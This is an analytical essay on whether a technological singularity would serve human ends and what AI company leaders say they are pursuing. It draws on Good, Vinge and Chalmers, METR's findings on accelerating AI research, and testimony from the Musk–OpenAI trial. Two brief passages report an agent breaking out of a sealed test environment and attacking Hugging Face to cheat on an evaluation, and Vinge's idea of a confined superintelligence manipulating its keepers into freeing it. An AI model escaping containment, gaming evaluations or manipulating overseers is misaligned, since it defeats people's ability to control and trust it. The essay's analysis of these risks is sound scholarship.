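# Would a Technological Singularity Serve Human Ends, and What Are Its Builders Pursuing?

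## What is meant by a singularity and by human ends?

A technological singularity is a period in which machines surpass human intelligence and technological change becomes very fast and hard to foresee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or society intend. For decades the singularity interested mainly a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. Today companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the head of one of them thinks the singularity has begun. So it matters now whether a singularity would serve human ends, meaning the things people value for their own sake.

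### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is an argument from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, its successor could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and believed that human survival depended on building it early.

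Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the phrase often leave out this condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and made it widely known a decade later. (John von Neumann had used it earlier in conversation, apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress.) In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's condition in full and did not believe anyone could meet it. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that locking it up would not help. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the readers would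 surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

Vinge added a claim about knowledge to Good's argument. Vinge described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed it first, because their job was to extrapolate and they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which emphasizes the accelerating pace of technology in general. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people and computers to more or less merge around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

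Academic philosophers mostly ignored the argument for a singularity until David Chalmers laid it out in steps. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. "Soon" means within decades. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. On prevention, Chalmers differs from Vinge, who thought that every advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a country which banned it would merely hand it to someone else. Chalmers also noted that the whole argument assumes intelligence is a single thing that comes in degrees, so that a machine can be ranked above a person.

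### Three claims under one word

These writers made different claims, which Chalmers sorts using a scheme from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good's claim is about feedback, in which machines improve the design of machines. Kurzweil's is about accelerating change across all of technology. Vinge's distinctive claim is that there is a limit to prediction.

Feedback and speed can each occur without the other. Machines could design better machines without progress speeding up, if each generation were so much harder to design than the last that the gains shrank. Change could also accelerate because there were more researchers and more money, with no machine designing anything. Together, feedback and speed could produce extremely rapid growth. Suppose that machines as clever as human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers themselves.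 The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out the infinity, but Chalmers argued that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could go a very long way before it stopped.

If the singularity is defined as a limit to prediction, it is hard to judge whether it would serve human ends. If Vinge was strictly right about that limit, nobody can say whether life afterwards would be good or bad, and the promise of cured diseases is as baseless as the warning of extinction. But Vinge did not hold to the limit strictly, since the same essay describes possible post-human worlds in some detail, several of them horrible. On a milder reading, we can foresee some broad features of life afterwards but not the details, so we can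 still argue about whether it would be good for people.

### Has it begun?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a much calmer singularity in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," Altman wrote. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing, so the metaphor resembles Vinge's opaque wall. Yet Altman forecast what lies beyond it, including AI systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots perhaps in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. In this account the singularity "happens bit by bit" as wonders become routine, and progress follows one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Altman also pointed out that researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, and called this a "larval version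 of recursive self-improvement" because people were still doing much of the work.

So Altman keeps the feedback and the acceleration but drops most of the break. One problem is that it is hard to see what would count against this version. If every point on the curve feels normal to the people living through it, the fact that life feels normal now is not evidence that the singularity has yet to arrive.

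In July 2026 Altman went further, telling the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. These models were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

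Jackson is right about the incident, which shows little more than a failure of containment. But neither Good nor Chalmers made independent goals part of the definition. Their test is whether machines are speeding up the design of machines, and better evidence on that came out in November.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to help from AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025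 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace in that period.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, to between four and nine times its previous level. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also allows for the easy ideas running out sooner and arrives at roughly tenfold. Cotra acknowledges that the calculation is rough, though Anthropic's own staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

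The case concerns one company, and outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion unsurprising but grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. Still, the feedback that Good described in 1965 now appears to be under way in at least one laboratory, with people still involved.

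The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has forecast how long they will stay in it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows things down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

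That forecast should not count as independent evidence, because METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on it. The acceleration the forecasters now infer also surprised them badly. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance. Predicted dates in this field have a poor record. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's early guess, which he later disowned, was 2021. Both predictions were too early. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, which now looks too slow.

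### What counts as a human end

METR's "well specified tasks" are the part of the problem on which progress is easiest to measure. What people want from life is badly specified, and philosophers have long argued about it. They usually sort the answers into three accounts of well-being, a division familiar from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

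Suppose machines do all the work in a woman's town, and do it better than anyone there could. They cook, teach, treat the sick and write songs. She is healthy and has pleasant company. Nobody needs anything from her, she has no projects, and on most days she is content. Is her life going well?

A hedonist should say yes, as long as the contentment is real and lasts. Boredom would be a flaw, but a machine that can do everything else could presumably prevent it. Some people take this answer as a reason to reject hedonism, and Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which feeds its user pleasant illusions, is the best-known example of this objection.

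On a desire theory, how well her life goes depends on what she wants. If she has always wanted to be a doctor and still does, her life lacks something, however cheerful she feels. But if the wish faded once the machines made it pointless, or if they talked her out of it, the simple form of the theory gives no grounds for objection. Many desire theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if she were thinking clearly and well informed, which would include knowing how her wishes had changed.

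Altman similarly defines alignment as getting AI to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which satisfies a short-term preference for scrolling at the expense of a long-term one. By that standard, AI can be misaligned even when its user is contented, so Altman's definition is not simply hedonistic. The difficulty is that some person or machine has to decide which of a person's wants are the ones they "really" have. Vinge anticipated this problem in 1993, when he imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities that could grant "your every safe wish (whatever that means)".

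An objective-list theorist would approve of much in her life but find achievement missing. How much is missing depends on what "nothing to do" means. If it means only that nobody needs her work, she could still achieve something by learning the cello or raising children. If she does nothing except receive, the theorist has a serious objection. She could reasonably reply that it is not obvious why a philosopher's list should determine how well her life is going when she is happy and wants nothing on it.

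The accounts disagree much less about most of what people hope AI will do than this case suggests. All of them imply that a child who does not die of malaria is better off. They disagree about what makes people better off once urgent needs are met, which is the condition a successful singularity is supposed to bring about.

### Three questions that run together

In the same podcast interview, Altman said superintelligence would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Whether that is true depends on three separate questions.

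Would the change be good if it went as planned? This question assumes that the machines do as they should. The accounts of well-being apply here, and so does the problem of the contented woman.

One question is whether a singularity would go as planned. Good's condition about docility concerns this question, as do the estimates of catastrophe that many researchers have offered. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and want an industry-wide pause. Someone who shares that worry could still think the planned outcome would be splendid, and could sign the same petition as someone who trusts the engineers completely but thinks the result would be hollow.

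A singularity that is good for the world on average could still be bad for some people, and Altman himself expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear. He proposes first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company ...". Solving alignment would not bring about that wide access. An aligned system does what its developers or society intend, and if those intentions conflict, some of them will not be carried out. It is also unclear who would be around to benefit. Vinge pictured a universe full of benevolent gods at humanity's service, then added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. Present-day advocates of the singularity also disagree about whether a world of such beings would have served human ends or replaced them with other ends.

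## What do the builders say they want?

In their writing, the heads of the leading AI companies give four kinds of reasons for building AI. They want to benefit people in ways such as better health, more wealth and more control over their own lives. They want knowledge for its own sake. They want to keep the technology out of worse hands. And some want to make a mind greater than any human one, apparently for its own sake. Most give several of these reasons, but it helps to consider them separately because a reason that justifies curing cancer may not justify building superintelligence.

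### Health and wealth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the most personal reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist who hoped to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family and himself. He moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months earlier, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases, make economic growth much faster, and bring about a renaissance of democracy.

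By this account, Amodei wanted the treatments first and came to AI as a way of getting them. Health is among the least disputed human ends, so this is a strong reason to pursue whatever produces the treatments. But if narrower AI could produce most of them, it would be a reason to pursue narrower AI.

Narrow AI systems have already done a lot. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and within a year its makers had used it on all 200 million proteins known to science. AlphaFold cannot plan or hold a conversation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave three conditions for this kind of success in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview with a Google colleague (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). The problem should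 amount to a search through an enormous number of combinations, there should be enough data or a good simulator, and there should be a clear quantity to maximize or minimize. Hassabis thinks many problems qualify. Deciding which question about a disease is worth asking does not obviously qualify, and Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. So the medical case supports a great deal of narrow AI and probably some general AI, but it is much less clear that it supports superintelligence.

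Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has based a programme on this distinction. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) proposes very capable systems that tend to specialize, have limited autonomy and stay subordinate to people. His examples are medicine, clean energy and a companion for everyone who wants one. He thinks specialized systems would be easier to contain than an unbounded general one, and admits he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain the general one. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

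His examples don't all fit the proposal well. The companion is meant to help with learning, work and emotional support, which is a very general job. The medical example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20 per cent for doctors working without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. MAI-DxO has a narrow job, but it works by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it did best with one of OpenAI's. A narrow product can therefore still depend on some company building general AI.

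Sam Altman puts wealth and science ahead of any particular cure. In his 2025 post on the singularity, he expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two "(and good governance)", he wrote, "we can theoretically have anything else". That claim depends heavily on the good governance. Abundance in this sense is a means, and Altman mostly leaves people to decide what to use it for. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) places abundance both in the company's mission and in "the economic engine that drives our business", since cheaper intelligence brings more use and more revenue. Cheap machines that match people at most work would provide much of this wealth, but Altman's hope of compressing a decade of research into a month would need something closer to superintelligence.

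### Power over one's own life

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that abundance matters less than what each person can do. Everyone would have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals, "be a better friend" and become the person they aspire to be. He expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". Their main computers would be devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. When Meta reported its annual results in January 2026, he said he looked forward to advancing personal superintelligence that year.

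OpenAI has moved towards the same idea. In June 2026 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy whose gains are widely shared, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. In November Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, opened OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

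Personal power is a means by design. It comes close to a desire theory of well-being, since it gives people help in getting what they want and leaves the wanting to them. The attraction is that no company has to decide what a good life is. (Zuckerberg does drop a few hints, and the glasses are one of them.)

Personal superintelligence could help everyone learn the cello or look after a bad knee, but people also want many things they can only get at one another's expense. If two candidates for the same job each have a superintelligence, one of them still loses, and neither has gained any power relative to the other.

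The builders' examples are also modest. Altman and Pachocki mention understanding a medical bill, learning a skill, starting a small business and caring for an ageing parent. AI can already help with all of these. Only the last item on their list, making a scientific discovery, comes close to needing a superhuman machine.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that takes away humanity's control over its own future. This promise is conditional, and it means little until somebody specifies what losing control would look like.

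### Knowledge for its own sake

Hassabis is the clearest example of a builder who wants knowledge. He told Manyika that as a child he was "haunted" by questions about the nature of reality and consciousness, such as what time and gravity are, and that he has always seen AI as potentially the ultimate tool for answering them. He told Fortune that AI was also a way to understand our own minds. When Manyika asked about benefits to humanity, Hassabis put health first, especially diseases that mostly affect poorer parts of the world, then energy, climate and the environment. The motive he describes differs from the benefit he ranks highest, and he is open about this.

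For Hassabis, knowledge is an end in itself, and it appears on most objective lists of what makes a life go well. He seems to want both to understand the universe and to make discoveries, since he finds nothing "more thrilling" than discovering something new for the first time. If a machine worked out how gravity fits with quantum physics, that would satisfy his wish to understand, provided people could follow the explanation, but people would have lost the chance to discover it first. For the next decade or so, he expects AI to make people perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient while they still supply the hypotheses, which would let him both understand and discover. He is less sure about the period after that, when AI might become more like a collaborator.

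Elon Musk gave his company xAI the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe" when he launched it in July 2023. He also expects this goal to keep people safe, arguing that a truly curious AI would want humanity to continue because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But curiosity would give people little protection, since biologists find laboratory mice very interesting and still treat them in ways few people would want to be treated.

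Musk and Hassabis do not need a superintelligence to pursue knowledge, since physicists were already doing so without one. They need it only if the remaining questions are beyond human ability, or if they want the answers within their own lifetimes. Their curiosity is a reason to build better scientific tools, but it cannot settle how much of humanity's safety is worth risking to get the answers sooner.

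### Keeping it out of worse hands

Besides these reasons for the technology to exist, Amodei has a reason for his own company to build it, which is that somebody worse might do so otherwise. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he wrote in November. In September he had argued that declining to build it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

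Amodei worries about governments controlling AI, while the group Altman worries about could include a competitor. In a July podcast interview, Altman described the central struggle of the AI era as one between "AI authoritarianism" and freedom, and warned of a small group of people or companies trying to control AI, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*. Two months later he declared OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity" and again warned against a few entities holding the power, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

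This aim is only a means. It would apply equally to a weapon that did nobody any good, and it doesn't describe the life people would lead afterwards. Whether it requires superintelligence depends on what other people are going to build. If no rival were trying to build it, the argument would give no reason to start. Once several are trying, each one's progress gives the others more reason to continue, including the rivals the first company had in mind.

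Amodei's partial answer is that a careful company can set standards that competitors then copy, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies take much more interest in a practice after a few such messages. This is a plausible way to spread good habits among American companies that compete for the same engineers, but it would do less to influence a foreign government. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

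### A mind greater than ours

China has builders with the same ambition. The clearest case is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, which releases its models openly. The evidence is mostly a leak, with some corroboration. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that transcripts of a nearly four-hour meeting with potential investors in May spread on Chinese social media in July 2026, and that DeepSeek did not confirm they were authentic. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had already reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI. A Chinese newspaper later obtained a record of the meeting and cited an institution involved in the investment as vouching for it, according to *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of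 AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The fullest collection of remarks is elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). It has 52 and comes with a warning that some of the wording may be slightly off. Liang describes AGI as DeepSeek's long-term vision and products as by-products on the way to it. He wants DeepSeek's models to be useful first to its own developers, because he thinks that is the fastest route. Once models can keep learning as people do, he expects a "gradual singularity" in which they can do everything humans can, including developing better AI. He expects capable robots to come after that.

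Liang says surprisingly little there about what AGI is for. He says an ordinary person needs labour rather than a computer, which is why he thinks intelligence may end up in robots. He also recalls staff cheering when DeepSeek cut the price of a model to a quarter, since they had built it so that everyone could use it fully. And he has no doubt that AGI will be worth a great deal of money. He cares about access, but AGI is his fixed goal, and he justifies nearly everything else by whether it helps DeepSeek reach it.

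Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, started a company called Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. It has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In their founding statement, they do not explain what people would use it for. This is the only aim here that requires superintelligence by definition, and it is also the vaguest about life afterwards. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. Such an AI might be very kind and still not put human ends first.

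Altman sometimes sounds like this too. In July 2026 he said of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life" (quoted in Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). A year earlier he had written that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". The first quotation is a podcast remark and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests he wants more than higher productivity. None of these builders proposes replacing humanity with machines, although some other technologists do.

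The table lists each builder's main statement.

| Builder | Stated aim | Kind of aim | Where stated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy, faster science | Goods for people | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki | Automated AI researcher, faster growth, a personal AGI for everyone | Goods for people | Altman and Pachocki, *Built for broad benefit* | June 2026 |
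| Dario Amodei | Treatments for disease; keeping authoritarian states from building AI first | Goods for people; worse hands | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and its sequel | September and November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Understanding reality; then health, energy and climate | Knowledge; goods for people | Interview, Hassabis and Manyika | Winter/Spring 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | A superintelligence for each person's own goals | Goods for people | Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* | July 2025 |
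| Mustafa Suleyman | Specialized AI under human control | Goods for people | Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | November 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Understanding the universe | Knowledge | xAI's launch announcement | July 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | A safe superintelligence | A greater mind | Safe Superintelligence's founding statement | June 2024 |
| Liang Wenfeng | AGI, at prices people can afford | A greater mind; goods for people | Leaked remarks collected by the outlet elsewhere | May 2026 |

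### Personal tools or automated work?

Zuckerberg presents his aim as a break with the rest of the industry. He wrote that others believe superintelligence should be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He didn't name them, but OpenAI is one candidate, since its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition describes a capability rather than a goal, however, and by June 2026 Altman and Pachocki were rejecting full automation as both unfulfilling and dangerous, writing that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The stated aims of Meta and OpenAI are now much the same.

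Zuckerberg overstated the contrast. A personal superintelligence that can do whatever its owner wants can presumably do its owner's job, and the owner's employer can have one too. Whether the owner keeps the job then depends on what the employer prefers to pay for, even if the builder sincerely wants to empower people. Zuckerberg does not explain what people would live on if nobody needed to hire them, and a share of what the machines produce would look a lot like the dole.

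In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever also worried about a future in which everyone has an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's interests in politics, and occasionally sends a short report, and the owner tells it to keep going. Sutskever thought the owner would be in a precarious position, because a person who may be rich and well represented has still stopped taking part. He suggested that people could become partly AI themselves, though he said he did not like this solution. Altman has also written that some people will probably choose to "plug in" to a computer through a brain interface, though he expects many others to go on living much as before.

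Suleyman disagrees with most of the other builders about how general AI should be. Zuckerberg's assistant, OpenAI's personal AGI and Liang's replacement for labour all have to be good at nearly everything, because people want help with nearly everything. Suleyman would give up some of that generality for more control. He grants that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, so his version could lose to them even if it is better. Presumably for this reason, he asks companies and governments to coordinate.

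### What would people do all day?

The builders differ most about ordinary life after they succeed. At an investment forum in November 2025, Musk predicted that work would become optional within ten to twenty years. People could still choose to work, just as some people grow vegetables they could buy in a shop. Altman predicts nearly the opposite. In the July interview, he said that the four-hour working week never arrived despite advances in technology, and that people in a world with superintelligence would be busier. Both could be right if people kept busy by choice. But Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, so people may be busy with things they aren't paid to do.

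Hassabis looks forward to "radical abundance" by 2050. He expects a turbulent transition first, according to Lichtenberg (2026). In a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that life after AGI would be "uncharted territory". That is more candid than a detailed forecast would be, but it also means that one of the people closest to building AGI cannot say what living with it would be like.

Suleyman wants AI to "support and grow human roles", but does not say which roles would grow once AI had outdone people at them. Altman and Pachocki are more specific. They think a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". Someone has to decide that, but most people now spend little of their day on it, and it is hard to see how it could occupy eight billion people full-time while machines carried out their decisions.

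## Do the stated aims explain what the builders do?

Public essays are weak evidence of motive. Investors, recruits and regulators read them, so even a builder who wanted only money would have good reason to write about curing disease. Private records are stronger evidence, because the writer usually had nobody to impress. Admissions that hurt the person making them are also stronger evidence, and American courts trust them more than ordinary hearsay. Giving up money or power is stronger evidence too, since people rarely give up much for an aim they don't hold.

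None of this is conclusive. People put passing moods in their diaries, and a rich person can gain a good reputation by making a sacrifice they hardly notice. It also matters when a statement was made. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to promote then, so the remark is better evidence of what he believed than the same words would be today.

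### The Musk trial

The most informative private records came out in a federal court in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of trying to "steal a charity" by turning it into a for-profit business. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports that he sought about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit and the removal of both men.

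Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes a journal entry Brockman wrote in 2017, while the founders were arguing about how to raise more money: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On the witness stand, he agreed that his stake was now worth close to $30 billion and that he had put in no money to get it. He explained that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman struggled to answer and finally conceded that he had not, according to Local News Matters.

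In another, more damaging entry, Brockman foresaw "a very nasty fight" over a for-profit company and wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He was conceding that the accusation would be fair, and a private admission against his own interest is about as good as evidence of this kind gets.

The question about the billion is harder to interpret. Musk's lawyers chose it from Brockman's journal because it looked bad. When he wrote it, Brockman had already spent more than a year and a half building AI at a nonprofit, and he was weighing what legal form the work should take. The entry is therefore good evidence that money affected his view of the legal form, but much weaker evidence that money was why he wanted AGI.

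Brockman defended himself mainly by pointing to results. The nonprofit's stake in the business is worth as much as $200 billion, which he said makes it "one of the most resourced" charities in the world. He also cited its work on public health and a partnership on Alzheimer's research, and testified that he never promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If the figures are right, the charity gained a great deal from the for-profit company. But that doesn't explain why Brockman needed $30 billion, since the founders could have enriched the charity and taken less for themselves.

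The trial was just as revealing about Musk. Altman testified that Musk had wanted total control of any for-profit company and, at first, 90 per cent of the equity. When the other founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk reportedly said that control should perhaps pass to his children. Altman is not a neutral witness, but Musk's own emails support part of his account. Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI, and wrote that Tesla was "the only path to be a counterweight to Google", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The other founders' objections to one-man control had limits, since Brockman and Sutskever had proposed a structure that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of them 11 per cent.

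Musk also admitted, when asked, that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI had the same problem. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued in her closing that if Musk really believed AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he could have founded one in 2023 instead of a for-profit competitor.

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying." Altman disputed this and said he had not tried to deceive anyone. If Sutskever is right, Altman's public statements deserve less trust, but that alone would not show why he lied.

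On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on a deadline, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission, so the verdict is not a finding about their motives.

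### Money, curiosity and rivalry

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, doubts that anyone in the industry thinks much about where AI is going. "For the owners of the companies, what's driving the research is short-term profits," he told Rogelberg (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*. He said researchers pursue "little goals" that interest them, such as getting a computer to recognize things in images.

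The pursuit of short-term profit seems the wrong explanation for companies that build only AI. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic, founded in 2021, has only recently had two profitable quarters in a row. Nobody looking for quick profits would have waited that long. The hope of gigantic profits later fits much better. The online essay *Keep the Future Human* explains that hope on the grounds that AGI could replace workers one for one, and labour costs are a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. A company that captured even a small part of that would take in trillions a year.

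Curiosity fits what many researchers, including Hassabis, say about themselves. It explains why talented people enjoy the work, but not why investors spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

The trial supplied unusually good evidence of rivalry. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described the staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk announced his departure. Achiam thought Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what somebody else would do with it. When Achiam told him this sounded unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Achiam has an interest in the case because his stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million, but Brockman's account of the meeting was similar.

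This kind of rivalry is hard to separate from the stated aim of keeping AI out of worse hands. Musk feared Google, and his co-founders at OpenAI came to fear him. Each could sincerely believe he was the safer choice, and that belief would lead to much the same behaviour as ambition alone.

### Power and ideology

Some critics think the talk of danger is itself a way of gaining power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan argues that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The 2017 fight over control of OpenAI shows that the founders cared a great deal about power, at least about keeping it from one another.

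If frightening people reliably brought power, more executives would do it. Zuckerberg, who has as much power as any of them, said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. The executives who warn of catastrophe have lately asked governments to take authority over their companies. They could still be seeking influence over the rules, but their request fits poorly with the argument that only the companies can be trusted.

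The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres offered an ideological explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, mostly libertarian form of it), singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their members have variously hoped to enhance human beings, bring about the singularity, spread through space, reason better, do good more efficiently and protect the far future. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this inheritance explains why so many people are trying to build AGI, even though narrow systems with a defined purpose would be easier to test and more useful.

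Some of the people building and funding AI have personal connections to longtermism and work on existential risk. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of existential risk work, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Musk called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

People in these movements have objected strongly. In 2023, the transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the argument, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing out that transhumanism has a left-wing, egalitarian tradition. Ozy Brennan, who writes from within effective altruism, complained in 2024 that the acronym lumps together groups that disagree on many things.

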